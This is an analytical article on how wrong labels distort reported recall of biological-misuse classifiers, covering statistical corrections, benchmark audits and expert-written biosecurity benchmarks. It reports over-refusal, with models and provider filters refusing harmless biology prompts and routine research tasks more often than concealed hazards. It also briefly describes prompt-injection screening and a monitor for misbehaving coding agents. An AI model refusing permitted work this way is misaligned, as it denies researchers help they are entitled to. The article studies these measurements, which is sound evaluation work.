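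The formula for *R* ignores the opposite mistake, where a conversation labelled harmless contains real practical help. If a classifier misses such a conversation, its reported recall stays the same. If it flags the conversation, the scoring charges it with a false alarm. Suppose that a corpus contains *N* correctly labelled harmful conversations and *H* hidden ones, and that the classifier flags a share *t* of the hidden ones. Its true recall is then

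(*Nr* + *Ht*)/(*N* + *H*).

If all 277 "harmful" labels in Tang's test are right but 22 of the 223 "harmless" conversations, about a tenth, are really harmful, there would be 299 harmful conversations. GPT-5.4 flagged all 277 and ten of the 223, so its true recall would be between 93% (277 of 299), if none of the ten were harmful, and 96% (287 of 299), if all of them were. Its false-positive rate would be 5% in the first case and zero in the second, so what Tang counts as disruption to legitimate research could be correct detection. A biologist could find out how many of the ten are harmful by reading them. BioGuard flagged 80 of the 277 and none of the 223, so its recall would be 27% (80 of 299).

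Like the assumed purity of 0.8, the figure of 22 is invented. Neither is an estimate of the actual error rates in Tang's corpus.

Harmful conversations labelled harmless distort reported recall most when the classifier misses the same ones as the labeller (the person or process that assigned the labels), because recall is then measured mainly on harmful conversations that are easy to recognise. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) analysed shared misses and shared false alarms together in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* and found that the combined bias can go either way. In one of their examples, the test and the reference used to judge it each correctly identify 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, and their errors are moderately correlated. The test's measured recall is then too low if the disease is rare and too high if it is common.

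To see why, suppose a classifier and a labeller have those same 80% rates, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful conversations that the labeller recognised, 40% of the harmful ones it missed and 60% of the harmless ones it mislabelled. In a corpus that is half harmful, 80% of the "harmful" labels are right, and reported recall is 84%, above the true recall of 80%. In a corpus that is 5% harmful, only 17% of those labels are right, and reported recall falls to 65%. At low prevalence, the mislabelled harmless conversations outnumber the real cases, and even a classifier that shares many of the labeller's errors flags too few of them to keep reported recall from falling below true recall. Synthetic corpora tend to have a high prevalence (55% in Tang's), so inflated recall is the greater concern for them.

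### Why the problem grows when harm is rare

In a synthetic corpus, the generator's failure rate on the "harmful" instruction determines *p*, and adding more harmless conversations doesn't change it. Labels on real traffic work differently. Someone, or some model, has to pick the few harmful conversations out of an enormous number of harmless ones, and *p* is the precision of that labeller. Let *a* be its sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations it labels harmful) and *b* the share of harmless conversations it labels harmful. Its specificity is 1 − *b*. With these symbols, the earlier formula for precision becomes

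*p* = *aπ*/(*aπ* + *b*(1 − *π*)).

If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, ten times the prevalence assumed earlier, a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. A labeller with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity correctly labels 950 of them, but it also labels 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations as harmful. Only about 9% of its 10,940 "harmful" labels are right.

A classifier with a true recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, whose errors are independent of the labeller's, would flag about 902 of the 950 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,990 mislabelled ones. Its reported recall under those labels would be about 1,002 out of 10,940, or 9%. A perfect classifier would score slightly lower, at 8.7%, because it would flag none of the mislabelled conversations.

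The table below shows results for the same labeller at four levels of prevalence. Classifier A is the one just described. Classifier B has a lower true recall (80%) and a higher false-positive rate (5%).

| Prevalence | "Harmful" labels that are right | Reported recall of A (true recall 95%) | Reported recall of B (true recall 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 73.5% |
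| 1% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 11.5% |

To reach 90% purity at a prevalence of 0.1%, the labeller can mislabel only about one harmless conversation in 9,500. Few human reviewers are likely to be that consistent on dual-use material.

The same arithmetic applies to human labels in document search, where positives are less rare. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* gives figures for 48 topics from the TREC evaluation series, in which a second person relabelled documents that the topic's author had already judged. On average, the author judged 8.2% of the documents relevant, the second assessor judged 9.0% relevant, and both judged the same 4.2% relevant. If the author was right, the second assessor mislabelled only about 5% of the irrelevant documents, yet fewer than half of that assessor's "relevant" labels were correct.

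Wrong labels barely change the measured false-positive rate when harm is rare, because nearly all "harmless" labels are then right. Classifier A's true rate of 1% would be measured as 1.005% at the lowest prevalence in the table. Hui and Walter cite advice that Greenberg and Jekel drew from this asymmetry in 1969, which was to estimate a new test's false positives in a population where the disease is rare and its misses in one where the disease is common. For misuse classifiers, that means measuring false alarms on ordinary traffic and recall on a corpus with many harmful conversations. The rule is good for independent errors but doesn't protect against shared ones, which inflate recall most easily in the mostly harmful corpus.

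A raw count of labels is also a bad guide to how much misuse there is. The labeller in the example marks 1.09% of traffic as harmful, about eleven times the true share. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, supplied the standard adjustment. If *ρ* is the share of conversations labelled harmful, the estimated prevalence is

*π* = (*ρ* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

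Here that gives (0.01094 − 0.01)/0.94, or 0.1%, and the formula for *p* then gives the label purity.

The adjustment works only if the analyst knows *a* and *b* for the traffic being measured, and at low prevalence it is very sensitive to *b*. If the analyst took *b* to be 1.1% instead of 1.0%, the estimated prevalence would be slightly below zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible value like this means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share. In their example, the adjustment lowers an estimate of HIV prevalence among 225 pregnant participants from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people. The labeller might well make more or fewer mistakes on real conversations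 than on generated ones, so a developer who measured *b* on generated conversations could also have the wrong value for real traffic.

### When the wrong classifier wins

In the last row of the table, B overtakes A in reported recall. When over 90% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, reported recall mostly measures how often a classifier flags harmless conversations, and B flags them five times as often as A. For these two classifiers, the order reverses once fewer than about 21% of the "harmful" labels are right, even without shared errors.

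When a classifier makes the same errors as the labels, a few wrong labels can be enough to rank it above a better one. Suppose the purity *p* is 0.9. A careful classifier with a true recall of 95% that flags 2% of the mislabelled conversations has a reported recall of 85.7%. A crude classifier that reacts to alarming words, with a true recall of 90%, flags all the mislabelled conversations and has a reported recall of 91%. At this purity, the crude classifier ranks higher whenever its lead in *q*, the share of mislabelled conversations flagged, is more than nine times its deficit in true recall, *r*. At a purity of 0.8, the lead only has to be more than four times the deficit. A developer who chose between the two by this benchmark would pick the classifier that misses more misuse and quite possibly blocks more legitimate users.

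Research on document search gives some reason to worry less about wrong labels. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites several studies in which replacing one set of human labels with another changed the systems' scores but barely changed their order. In one study, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.938, where 1 means an identical order. But the paper notes a larger effect for systems that people had tuned by hand or by training classifiers. In TREC's exercise on legal documents, correcting the assessors' mistakes changed the relative scores considerably.

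The kind of labeling error also matters. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff simulated "conservative" assessors, who accept too few documents as relevant, and "liberal" ones, who accept too many. Rankings stayed stable with conservative assessors but became unreliable with liberal ones. Constructed labels resemble those of a very liberal assessor, because every text written to the "harmful" instruction is labeled harmful even if the generator failed to produce anything harmful. The reassuring results on human labels therefore probably don't apply to constructed labels.

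### Correcting a score without a perfect reference

If *p* and *f* are known and the errors are independent, Gart and Buck's result can run in reverse:

*r* = (*R* − (1 − *p*)*f*)/*p*.

This correction turns the reported 85.7% in the first example back into 95%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues show in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* that Staquet and colleagues' later estimators are a simplified form of the same correction. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not extra evidence that the answer is right.

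The correction overshoots when the classifier and the labels share errors. Suppose the classifier has a true recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, but flags 30% of the mislabelled conversations. With *p* at 0.9, its measured recall is 88.5%, which the correction raises to 98.1%. If it flags all the mislabelled conversations, its measured recall is 95.5%, close to the true value, but the correction raises it to an impossible 105.9%. An analyst who sees 105.9% can tell that the errors aren't independent, but could mistake 98.1% for the classifier's true recall.

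Yue and Vance found an overshoot of this kind in real data. Toxicity in the crowd's labels fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth. Haiku's labels showed a rise of 0.93 points per level instead, because deeper replies contain "you" more often. A textbook correction for Haiku's overall error rates increased this false rise to 2.02 points. Such a correction assumes that the errors are uniform and have weakened the true pattern, so it strengthens any pattern in the labels.

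Hui and Walter dealt with the case in which nobody knows the error rates of either test. Their method applies two tests to the same people in two populations with different prevalences. Each population yields four combinations of results, and since these add up to 100%, three of the proportions are free to vary. The two populations together supply six numbers. There are also six unknowns, a false-positive rate and a miss rate for each test and a prevalence for each population, so the equations have a solution. (They have two, in fact, because swapping "sick" and "healthy" throughout fits equally well. The analyst has to assume that the established test is better than chance.)

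The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. It estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis had found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. Because all 362 patients had the disease, that study could not show whether the two tests give false positives in the same healthy people.

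Two of the method's assumptions are doubtful when it is applied to two misuse classifiers, one synthetic corpus and one sample of real traffic. The first is that the two tests' errors are independent once the true state is fixed. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is doubtful for two skin tests, and two language models are hardly unrelated either. The second is that each test has the same error rates in both populations, but a classifier may do much better on tidy generated prompts than on what users type. Because the method uses six numbers to determine six unknowns, none are left over for checking these assumptions.

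A third rater supplies more data but doesn't remove the difficulty. Latent class analysis, a family of methods that infer error rates from patterns of agreement, still requires an assumption about how the raters' errors are related. Torrance (1994) studied the effect of dependent errors in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*. If two language models make the same mistake and a biologist disagrees with them, an analysis that assumes independent errors will tend to count the majority as right, and so overestimate the language models' accuracy and underestimate the biologist's.

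In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed estimating labelling error rates in legal document search by having an authority recheck a sample of the labels. This assumes that the authority is right. In a lawsuit, the responsible lawyer can decide what counts as relevant. No biologist can decide what is harmful in the same way, because a policy can settle what is forbidden but not whether a given text would actually help anyone, and experts can be wrong about whether it would. Still, the approach does not require errors to be independent. Once a qualified reviewer has identified the mislabelled conversations in a sample, the developer can count how many of them the classifier flagged instead of guessing *q*.

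## Checking labels: what audits find and how a reviewed sample corrects recall

How much such a review would change a reported recall depends on how many labels are wrong. Most of the synthetic corpora described above have no measured error rate, so the nearest evidence comes from audits of other benchmarks, where an answer key or a set of software tests serves as the label.

### Error rates in benchmarks that people had already checked

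*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. An algorithm flagged labels as likely errors, and crowd workers confirmed about half of them. The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the labels the algorithm did not flag.

Recent audits of harder benchmarks have found far higher rates. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the error rate of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, more than once. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in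 a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a full human review then led it to correct 135 of the original 350 problems and remove 12, which together make up 42% of the set.

Chance cannot explain the jump from 5% to 42%. If the true error rate were 42%, even a random subsample of only 20 problems would contain one error or none about three times in 10,000. The second reviewers most likely missed most of the errors, though the set may have changed between the reviews, and the 2026 review may have counted milder faults. If both reviews applied the same standard to similar problems, the earlier one caught about one error in eight. A biologist who skims a long technical conversation could similarly approve a wrong label.

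Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Higher scores are to be expected, since a wrong answer key usually marks a right answer as wrong.

### Audits of failures give the wrong rate

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 human-reviewed tasks, each with tests that a correct program should pass. OpenAI released it in 2024 and dropped it in 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or task description of 82 of them (59.4%).

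The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark, not 59%. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Those may have a different kind of fault, such as tests so lenient that they accept bad programs. An audit of failures tends to miss such tests and find the ones that are too strict, because strict tests make models fail.

The same selection would distort an audit of misuse labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations labelled harmful are really harmless. A classifier that flags 95% of the truly harmful conversations and 2% of the mislabelled ones would leave about 48 harmful and 49 mislabelled conversations unflagged. An auditor who read only the unflagged conversations would find about half of those labels wrong, roughly ten times the true rate of 5%.

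OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed, the estimate covers all 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark, so it is a better guide than the 59.4% to how often tasks of this kind are faulty.

Selecting items because models fail them can also fill a benchmark with errors while people are still building it. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, kept only those that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, since a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing. Its reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Auditors who combined human experts with AI research tools later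 concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. A developer who builds a misuse benchmark from conversations that an earlier classifier missed runs the same risk unless experts check each label more carefully.

### Audits closer to misuse screening

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a case in which wrong scoring looked like a safety problem. One test uses difficult conversations based on production data to measure how often the model avoids output that breaks OpenAI's policies. On hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, while the earlier GPT-5.4 scored 0.943. OpenAI investigated and traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests do not break its policies. OpenAI explained this in a footnote and left 0.868 in the table.

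A developer who checks labels only after a bad result will correct the errors that lowered the score and keep those that raised it. Three earlier models had scored a perfect 1.000 on extremist content, and a perfect score gives nobody a reason to look for violations that the scoring missed. It is also unclear from the footnote whether the same translation requests had counted against the earlier models.

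In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a test of their own screening system, CASCADE. CASCADE looks for prompt injection, which is text planted to override an AI application's instructions. The labels for the 5,000 texts in the corpus came from the source collections or templates, with no independent annotation.

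The full system flagged 143 texts labelled harmless that a simpler rule engine had not flagged. The auditors read eight of them, chosen at random. One was an explicit request for software to take over a vehicle's controls, so its label was wrong. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which fits neither of the corpus's labels. As Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say, two anomalies in eight do not give an error rate. The exact 95% interval runs from 3% to 65% and applies only to the 143 texts, not to the whole corpus.

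About two thirds of the texts were made by putting a fixed wrapper around a body, nearly always another text from the corpus, and each copy has the same label as its source. The 5,000 texts therefore form at most 1,286 independent groups, the largest with eleven members. A wrong label is likely to recur in every copy, so reading eleven copies of one request effectively checks only one label. For a larger review, it is better to draw groups at random, review one text from each, and give each group its proper weight in the total.

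Even a perfect label review would leave some faults uncorrected. In this corpus, four wrappers appear only around malicious texts and one appears only around harmless texts. A rule that looks only for the four malicious wrappers catches 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, so the test would not show whether a classifier had learned to recognise attacks or wrappers.

Yue and Vance compared language models' toxicity labels with those of crowd raters on a sample of about 60,000 news comments. The majority of raters called 7.5% of the comments toxic. Claude Haiku flagged 65% of those, but also 18.8% of the others, so the crowd agreed with only about 22% of its "toxic" labels, a ­share called label purity. Claude Sonnet found more of the toxic comments (74.6%) but flagged 23.2% of the rest, and its purity was slightly lower, at 21%. These rates may not carry over to biological misuse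 screening, because crowd raters are not biologists and toxicity is a looser idea than biological misuse. They do show that most of a capable model's positive labels can be wrong by the human standard.

More careful prompting made the problem worse. Haiku's labels showed a false rise in toxicity among deeper replies, and this rise grew when the model was told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic. It also grew when the model was allowed to reason at length before answering.

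The human labels also depended on what the raters could see. Raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% of them toxic, while other raters who also saw the comment being answered called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Reviewers of misuse labels should therefore read everything the label covers, which means every turn if the label applies to a whole conversation.

Yue and Vance also prove that high overall agreement with human labels does not make a comparison between groups reliable. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 1 for perfect agreement. They show that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could still report either that toxicity rises with reply depth or that it falls. Similarly, by the bounds in the previous section, knowing only that 90% of Tang's "harmful" labels are right leaves BioGuard's recall anywhere from 21% to 32%. A review therefore has to estimate label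 accuracy separately for each BioGuard verdict as well as for each label.

### Reviewing a sample from every combination of label and verdict

Before drawing the sample, the developer has to decide what counts as a flag. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. In a run without its optional language-model review, its false-positive rate was 11.70% if both referrals and blocks counted as flags, and 1.51% if only blocks did.

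With that settled, the two labels and the two verdicts divide the corpus into four groups:

- labelled harmful and flagged
- labelled harmful and not flagged
- labelled harmless and flagged
- labelled harmless and not flagged

The developer draws conversations at random from each group, shuffles them together and removes the labels, the verdicts and any trace of the generator's instruction. A qualified reviewer then judges each conversation against the written policy. The developer hides the labels and verdicts because a reviewer who knows that the generator and the classifier both treated a conversation as harmful may hesitate to overrule them, and shuffles the conversations because a long run from one group would reveal which group they came from.

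The policy also has to tell reviewers how to treat borderline cases, because that choice can change measured recall substantially. OpenAI tested a monitor for misbehaving coding agents on real transcripts that its staff had labelled by severity. It reports recall of 97.6% on 21 clearly severe transcripts and 69% on 63 borderline ones. If the borderline transcripts counted as severe, recall on all 84 would be about 76%.

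The last step is to weight the results, because the reviewer reads a larger share of some groups than of others. If a group has *N* conversations and the reviewer finds *h* harmful ones among the *n* that she reads, the estimated number of harmful conversations in the group is

*H* = *N* × *h*/*n*.

The corrected recall is the sum of *H* over the flagged groups, divided by the sum of *H* over all groups.

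Suppose biologists reviewed BioGuard's test this way. The group sizes below come from the reconstructed counts for Tang's test, but the review results are invented. The last column shows how the corrected recall would change if one group's true share of harmful conversations were at either end of its exact 95% interval and the other groups stayed at their estimates.

| Group | Size | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful | Range of corrected recall |
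|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful, flagged | 80 | 40 | 38 | 76.0 | 29.8% to 33.7% |
| Labelled harmful, not flagged | 197 | 60 | 45 | 147.8 | 30.0% to 36.7% |
| Labelled harmless, flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no effect |
| Labelled harmless, not flagged | 223 | 50 | 2 | 8.9 | 29.9% to 33.8% |

The estimates add up to about 232.7 harmful conversations. BioGuard flagged 76 of them, so its recall rises from the reported 28.9% to 32.7%. It flagged only about 4 of the 53 conversations wrongly labelled harmful, so most of those had counted as misses.

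The same review would leave GPT-5.4's recall at 96% or more but raise its false-positive rate from 4.5% to 20–24%, much as assuming a purity of 0.8 did in the previous section.

### Harmful conversations in the "harmless" pool

The usual approximation puts BioGuard's corrected recall between about 29% and 36%. This range accounts only for which conversations the reviewers read, not for sampling error in the test set. In this small corpus, the largest part of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations labelled harmful. The reviewers also found 2 harmful conversations among the 50 they read from the "harmless" pool, which gives a very rough estimate of the rate, with an interval from 0.5% to 13.7%. In a pool of 223, that means between 1 and 31 hidden harmful conversations, but recall changes by only about four points across that range.

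In a larger pool, the same two finds would affect estimated recall more than anything else. Suppose the corpus held 22,300 conversations labelled harmless instead of 223, BioGuard still flagged none of them, and the reviewers again found 2 harmful ones among 50. Each find would then represent 446 conversations, so the estimate of hidden harmful conversations would be 892 and estimated recall would fall to 6.8%. That estimate would range from 2% to 23%, depending on the true share of harmful conversations in that pool. Uncertainty about the unflagged conversations labelled harmful would change it by less than half a percentage point.

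Even if reviewers found all 50 conversations harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share would be 5.8%, or about 1,300 conversations in the larger pool, and recall could be as low as 5%. With a pool this large, reviewers should spend most of their time on the conversations that everyone agrees are harmless. If the shares in the example are about right, the most efficient split of 150 reviews would assign about 140 to those conversations.

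An estimate based on a few finds is also sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly call 2% of harmless conversations harmful, they will produce about one false find in a sample of 50. A second reviewer should therefore check the two finds, mixed with conversations that the first reviewer passed. Rechecking only the finds can remove false ones but cannot recover harmful conversations that the first reviewer missed.

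### Why reviewing only the disagreements biases the result

A plan that takes less expert time is to send experts only the conversations on which the label and the classifier disagree, and to accept the label for the rest. In medicine this is called discrepant analysis. Laboratories used it in the 1990s to compare new genetic tests for infections with culture, an older method known to miss cases. They retested only the samples on which the two methods disagreed. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised the practice because it favours the new test.

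The bias follows from the arithmetic. Let *a* be the number of conversations labelled harmful that the classifier flags and *b* the number that it misses, so that the reported recall is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose that experts review only the disagreements. They find that *x* of the misses are really harmless and that *y* of the false alarms are really harmful. The new recall is

(*a* + *y*)/(*a* + *y* + *b* − *x*).

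Since *x* and *y* cannot be negative, this is never lower than *a*/(*a* + *b*). By the same reasoning, the false-positive rate can never rise, so the review can improve the classifier's figures but never worsen them, however bad the classifier is.

Reviewing only a classifier's misses inflates its measured recall, even if the classifier is a coin flip. If 1,000 conversations are labelled harmful but only 800 are, a coin that flags half of each kind has a true recall of 50%. Experts review its 500 misses and remove the 100 harmless conversations they find, but nobody reviews the 500 hits, which include the other 100. The coin's measured recall is then 500 out of 900, or 56%.

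In the BioGuard example, experts who reviewed only the disagreements would read only the unflagged conversations labelled harmful, and the corrected recall would be 80/(80 + 147.8), or 35.1%, instead of 32.7%. The effect is more serious for GPT-5.4, whose only disagreements with the labels are the ten "harmless" conversations it flagged. Experts could read all ten and find some of them harmful, which would lower the false-positive rate below the reported 4.5%. But they would not read the 277 conversations in which the invented review found about 53 wrong labels, so they would miss the true false-positive rate of 20% or more.

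The audits of SWE-bench Verified and CASCADE, and the footnote in the GPT-5.5 card, all started from items where a system's output differed from the label. Reviewing such items finds faults quickly and may be enough for a developer who is cleaning up training data. Correcting a measured rate also requires reviewing a random sample of the items where the output and the label matched.

### Combining a language model's labels with expert ones

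Expert time is limited, so a language model can label every conversation while experts check only some. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of labels without relying on the model's to be right. It uses the model's labels to make a first estimate for the whole corpus, then uses the expert sample to measure how far off that estimate is.

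Let *N* be the number of conversations and *n* the number that experts review, drawn at random. Write *J* for the model's label and *Z* for the expert's, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated number of harmful conversations is

Σ*J* over all conversations + (*N*/*n*) × Σ(*Z* − *J*) over the reviewed ones.

In an invented example, a model labels 600 of 10,000 conversations harmful. Experts review 500 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The model had labelled 32 of these harmful, but the experts reject 10 of the 32 and find 5 that the model missed, which leaves 27. The model's count is 5 too high in the sample, which scales to 100 in the whole corpus, so the corrected estimate is 500 harmful conversations.

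To estimate recall, the developer repeats the calculation for harmful conversations that the classifier flagged. Say the model labelled 440 flagged conversations harmful in the whole corpus. In the sample, the model labelled 24 flagged conversations harmful and the experts labelled 22. Scaled to the corpus, that difference gives a correction of −40, which lowers the estimate to 400. Recall is then 400 out of an estimated 500 harmful conversations, or 80%. Using the model's labels alone, it would have been 440 out of 600, or 73%.

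The experts' labels alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but adding the model's labels makes it more precise. With the model's labels, the 95% interval for the number of harmful conversations is about 500 ± 150. The experts' 500 labels alone would give 540 ± 200, and matching the narrower interval would take about 850 expert labels. The gain is large if the model and the experts rarely disagree. If they disagree often, the plain version of the method can be less precise than using the experts' labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the model's labels less weight when they are less useful.

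The correction works even if the model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, because the experts measure those mistakes directly. In return, it makes demands on the expert labels:

- They must come from the same corpus as the rest, and the developer must know each conversation's chance of selection.
- The model's labels for the reviewed conversations must come from the same version and prompt as its labels for the others.
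- There must be enough harmful conversations in the sample to reveal the model's errors.

The last requirement is hard to meet when harm is rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one, so the experts and the model will often agree on all 1,000. When they do, the correction and the usual estimate of its error are both zero, and the method would report a very precise number with almost no evidence for it. Agreement on all 1,000 shows only that the model probably misses fewer than about 3,000 harmful conversations in the million.

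Yue and Vance found a related failure in simulated audits of toxicity labels. Some of the trends they measured depended heavily on a few comments in short threads, and small uniform samples seldom included those comments. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the right value in 55% of the audits for the worst combination of labeller, corpus and statistic, compared with 79% for intervals from a related method, design-based supervised learning.

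The Threadsafe method is more likely to send a comment to human raters if the comment has a large effect on the result and a statistical model's prediction of their label is uncertain. It uses a tenth of its budget on a pilot sample, then updates the model in four waves as new labels arrive. It draws part of each wave uniformly, so every comment can be selected even if the model is wrong. It divides each correction by the comment's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate of a trend unbiased. In the simulations, its intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels.

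For misuse screening, the same approach would have experts review mainly the most suspicious-looking conversations among those labeled harmless, plus a smaller random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because a classifier is most likely to miss harmful conversations that look innocent. It is unclear how well this would work at the prevalence of real traffic, since at least 7.5% of the items in the corpora Yue and Vance used were positive.

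An older kind of correction doesn't require a random sample of the corpus. Experts label a calibration set, the developer calculates the language model's error rates on it, and an adjustment like Rogan and Gladen's removes the expected effect of those errors. The calibration set can contain as many harmful conversations as the experts have time to label. But the model must make errors at the same rates on the calibration set and the corpus, and for an estimate of recall it must also err equally often on flagged and unflagged conversations. If its error rates differ between flagged and unflagged conversations, the experts have to measure them separately for each group.

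This assumption failed badly when Yue and Vance tested such a correction on 471 combinations of labeller, corpus and trend, using 2,000 human labels each time. In 89% of the combinations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the right value less than 90% of the time, and in at least half they almost never contained it. The correction used the human labels only to calculate overall error rates, even though the labels were plentiful and came from the right corpus.

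All of these methods treat the expert's label as correct, as does rechecking labels in legal document search. An error that the biologists share would therefore remain in the corrected recall.

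## Benchmarks written and labelled by biology experts

The corrections above depend on the accuracy of the experts' labels. Several groups have built benchmarks in which biologists write the prompts and decide which ones a chatbot should refuse. Most of these test whole chatbots, where a refusal can come from the model or from a classifier that screens its traffic. The earlier measures still apply if refusals are counted as flags.

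### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The prompts fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts about the small body of knowledge that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon.
- Biomedical DURC has 149 prompts about "dual-use research of concern", which is legitimate work with notable potential for misuse.
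- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, 60 of which come close to a dangerous subject without requesting anything dangerous.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* recommends that models refuse Catastrophe Avoidance prompts for everyone, answer Biomedical DURC prompts only for verified researchers, and always answer Related Biology prompts. For scoring, BioTIER treats every user as a member of the general public, so a model should refuse all 398 prompts in the Catastrophe Avoidance and Biomedical DURC sets. This avoids the problem that the same prompt can be allowed for one user and forbidden for another.

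Experts reviewed every prompt in three rounds and included it only by consensus. The team then used a language model to look for gaps in coverage, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill them, which went through the same review.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 riskier prompts. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Of the 33 harmless prompts that it usually refused, 23 were close to a dangerous subject, and the other ten were about ordinary subjects such as protein engineering.

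A model's rank means little without the list of models it was compared with. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, another developer's model, refused 64.6% of the riskier prompts and ranked second of 13 models. About 20 of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested had scored higher.

Nearly all models failed on the same 12 prompts, which form one theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set. Marshall and colleagues keep the theme's subject confidential. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half of them. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the experts drew a stricter line than every developer does. Which explanation is correct matters most for the strictest models. Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered 22 of the 398 prompts, and ten of them belong to this theme. Without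 the theme, its miss rate would drop from 5.5% to 3.1%.

The scores also changed within weeks. When the team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the riskier prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed the same. The prompts and grading were identical, so the developers had probably changed their safeguards. Because live systems can change in this way, their recall figures should be reported with the date of the test.

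After expert review, the harmless prompts are still generally shorter and more conceptual than the harmful ones. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups partly by style, even if every label is correct.

### BioSecBench-Refusal

BioTIER's prompts request information directly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents, which are models that can open files and run software over many steps. Fourteen experts wrote 61 "routine" tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional projects whose hazard becomes clear only from analysing the supplied data.

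Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Because there were so few tasks, the two highest rates are uncertain by roughly 11 and 14 percentage points either way. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, which concealed their hazards.

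Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to surface wording. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had begun to reason. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The explanation is plausible, but the benchmark's design also contributes, because its routine tasks contain many alarming terms and its red-team tasks contain few. Any filter that reacts to such terms will refuse more routine tasks than red-team tasks, and the size of the gap depends on how the experts worded them.

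They also cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 combinations. That is weaker evidence, because a developer that is cautious for any reason will raise both rates. The combinations are also not independent, because they come from only ten models and four providers.

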